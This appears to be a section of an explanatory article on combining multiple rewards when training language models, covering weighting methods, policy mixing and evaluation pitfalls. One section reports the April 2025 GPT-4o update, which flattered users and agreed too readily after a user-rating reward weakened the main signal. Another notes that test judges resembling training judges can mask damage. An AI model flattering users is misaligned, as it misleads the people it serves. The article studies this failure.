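If correctness has a weight of 1 and brevity has a weight of w, a brief wrong answer gains w but loses 1 relative to a long correct one, so the correct answer earns the higher reward as long as w is below 1. A modest weight can therefore greatly change a secondary quality if the policy can improve it without sacrificing the main one. If brief thinking causes more mistakes, the two criteria conflict, and the balance depends on how much accuracy the policy loses with each reduction in length.

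This ideal case leaves out how algorithms process rewards. In the formula, doubling every weight moves the policy further from its starting point, but GRPO cancels the effect of the doubling. Consistent with this, Hamidieh and colleagues found that policies trained with GRPO moved about as far from the starting policy on combined rewards as on a single reward, whatever the reward's scale.

### Choosing weights after training

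A developer who wants five balances between helpfulness and brevity can train five policies, but this is expensive. Several methods instead let the developer or user choose the weights after training.

*Rewarded Soups* (Ramé, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) trains one copy of a model on each reward and then takes a weighted average of the copies' parameters. With weights of 70% on helpfulness and 30% on brevity, each parameter is 70% of its value in the helpfulness copy plus 30% of its value in the brevity copy. *Directional Preference Alignment* (2024) instead trains a single model that takes the weights as part of its input, so a user can request, for example, more helpfulness with less verbosity.

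Hamidieh and colleagues describe two newer methods that develop both ideas. A 2025 method trains a policy to take preference weights as input, and *PRISM* (2026) learns a separate prefix for each reward and combines the prefixes on one shared model. Hamidieh and colleagues also report that averaging parameters gives worse results as the number of combined models grows.

Their own method combines probabilities. If p₁ is the best policy for the first reward and p₂ the best for the second, and both started from p₀ with the same penalty, the best policy for α₁r₁ + α₂r₂ is proportional to

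p₀^(1 − α₁ − α₂) × p₁^α₁ × p₂^α₂

Suppose a model can give either a short or a long answer. A policy trained on correctness gives the short one 10% of the time, and a policy trained on brevity gives it 80% of the time. With a weight of 0.25 on brevity and 0.75 on correctness, the trained model gives the short answer 21% of the time. This rises to 40% with equal weights and 62% with a brevity weight of 0.75. The model's behaviour therefore shifts smoothly from the first policy towards the second as the weight on brevity increases.

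The method applies this mixture one token at a time, which only approximates applying it to a whole response. Hamidieh and colleagues checked the approximation by training policies directly on the combined rewards. On mathematics problems, the mixture's accuracy was within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained policy's, and its answers were on average within 15 tokens of that policy's in length. The best policy trained on only one of the two rewards could differ from the directly trained policy by as much as 10 points or 88 tokens.

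They also mixed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness in ratios of 3 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 3. The predicted policies achieved between 78% and 108% of the gain in reward from direct training across these and eight mixtures of general reward models. So a developer could preview the effect of different weights before doing a full training run.

The preview is less reliable for rare behaviour. Hamidieh and colleagues experimented on small language models, mostly with 0.6 billion parameters, and did not test whether the method predicts unintended effects. The method also has to run every component policy for each token it generates.

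One of their findings helps explain why changing weights sometimes has little effect. They trained 20 policies on 20 different automatic rewards, such as readability, formality and vocabulary diversity, and measured how many independent directions the policies' behaviour changed in. The policies varied along about half as many effective directions as the rewards did. If two rewards push the policy in nearly the same direction, moving weight from one to the other changes little, even when the rewards seem different.

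### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI attributed the problem partly to how the update combined rewards. The update added a reward signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened the influence of its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

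A developer can weaken a reward in this way without changing its weight. In an invented example, the main signal scores a candid answer 0.2 higher than a flattering one, and a new signal based on user ratings scores the flattering answer 0.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 1, the flattering answer gets the higher total once the new signal's weight exceeds 0.4. At that point the main signal's weight is still more than twice the new signal's, but the new signal has a larger score gap between the two answers.

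OpenAI's usual checks did not catch the change. Its offline evaluations looked good, and users in a limited trial seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but none of OpenAI's release tests specifically measured sycophancy. User approval in the trial was a poor safeguard because it partly measured the same thing as the new reward.

OpenAI changed several things at once, including how the model used memory and newer data, and did not publish versions trained with different weights. The incident shows a plausible way for a combined reward to fail in a deployed product, but we can't tell from it how much of the flattery came from the user ratings.

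### Conflict, steepness and the choice of test

Three differences between these experiments could explain much of the variation in their results, but the effects of these differences are hard to separate because no experiment varied all three.

How much the weights affect the trained model probably depends most on how much the criteria conflict. A single medical answer can often meet every criterion in its rubric, and the weights then have little effect on a capable policy. It is harder for an answer to be both short and complete, or for a model to refuse risky actions and still finish every task. In those cases, the weights determine how the policy trades one criterion off against the other.

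How much the criteria conflict also depends on the policy. A weak model may have to choose between criteria that a stronger one can meet together. The results for ICW fit this: its average lead over equal weights was smaller for models with higher initial scores, at 3.9 points for Qwen2.5-3B, 2.6 for Qwen2.5-7B and 2.1 for Qwen3-4B. With only three models, however, other differences between them could produce the same pattern.

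The steepness of the weights also matters. In the typical medical rubric, two of the eight criteria are essential. Equal weights give those two 25% of the total, and the labels of Gunjal and colleagues give them 36%. ICW with a ratio of 3 would give them 50% if it placed both above the other six and made no other distinctions. The predicted proportion of reordered pairs would then rise from 4–11% to 6–17%, depending on the correlations.

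Steeper weights change the trained model more, but don't necessarily improve it. Training only on essential criteria lowered the HealthBench score, and removing argument safety from the agents' reward raised their measured safety but made them less useful. More moderate changes in the weights can have effects too small to detect, as when Huang and colleagues replaced equal weights with fixed ones from GPT-4o.

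Finally, the test has to measure something the weights affect. HealthBench rewards broad coverage, so a policy that learned from many criteria will probably score higher on it than one that learned to prioritise the most important ones. Tool-calling accuracy could not show that a model had learned to think more briefly. If a score combines several qualities, a gain on one can cancel a loss on another, leaving the total flat even though the model's behaviour has changed.

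Even a suitable test can misstate the size of an effect if its judge resembles the one used in training. Gunjal and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini both to score responses during training and to evaluate the finished policies on HealthBench. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the damage from the weighted sum appeared much smaller when the test judge came from the same model family as the training judge. If the rubric and the test judge both overvalue polished prose, the benchmark will count the resulting shift towards polish as an improvement. Multiple-choice questions with known answers avoid this bias, and Gunjal and colleagues also tested on one such set, the science benchmark GPQA-Diamond. But these questions can't show whether a written answer leaves out a warning or buries it under less important advice.
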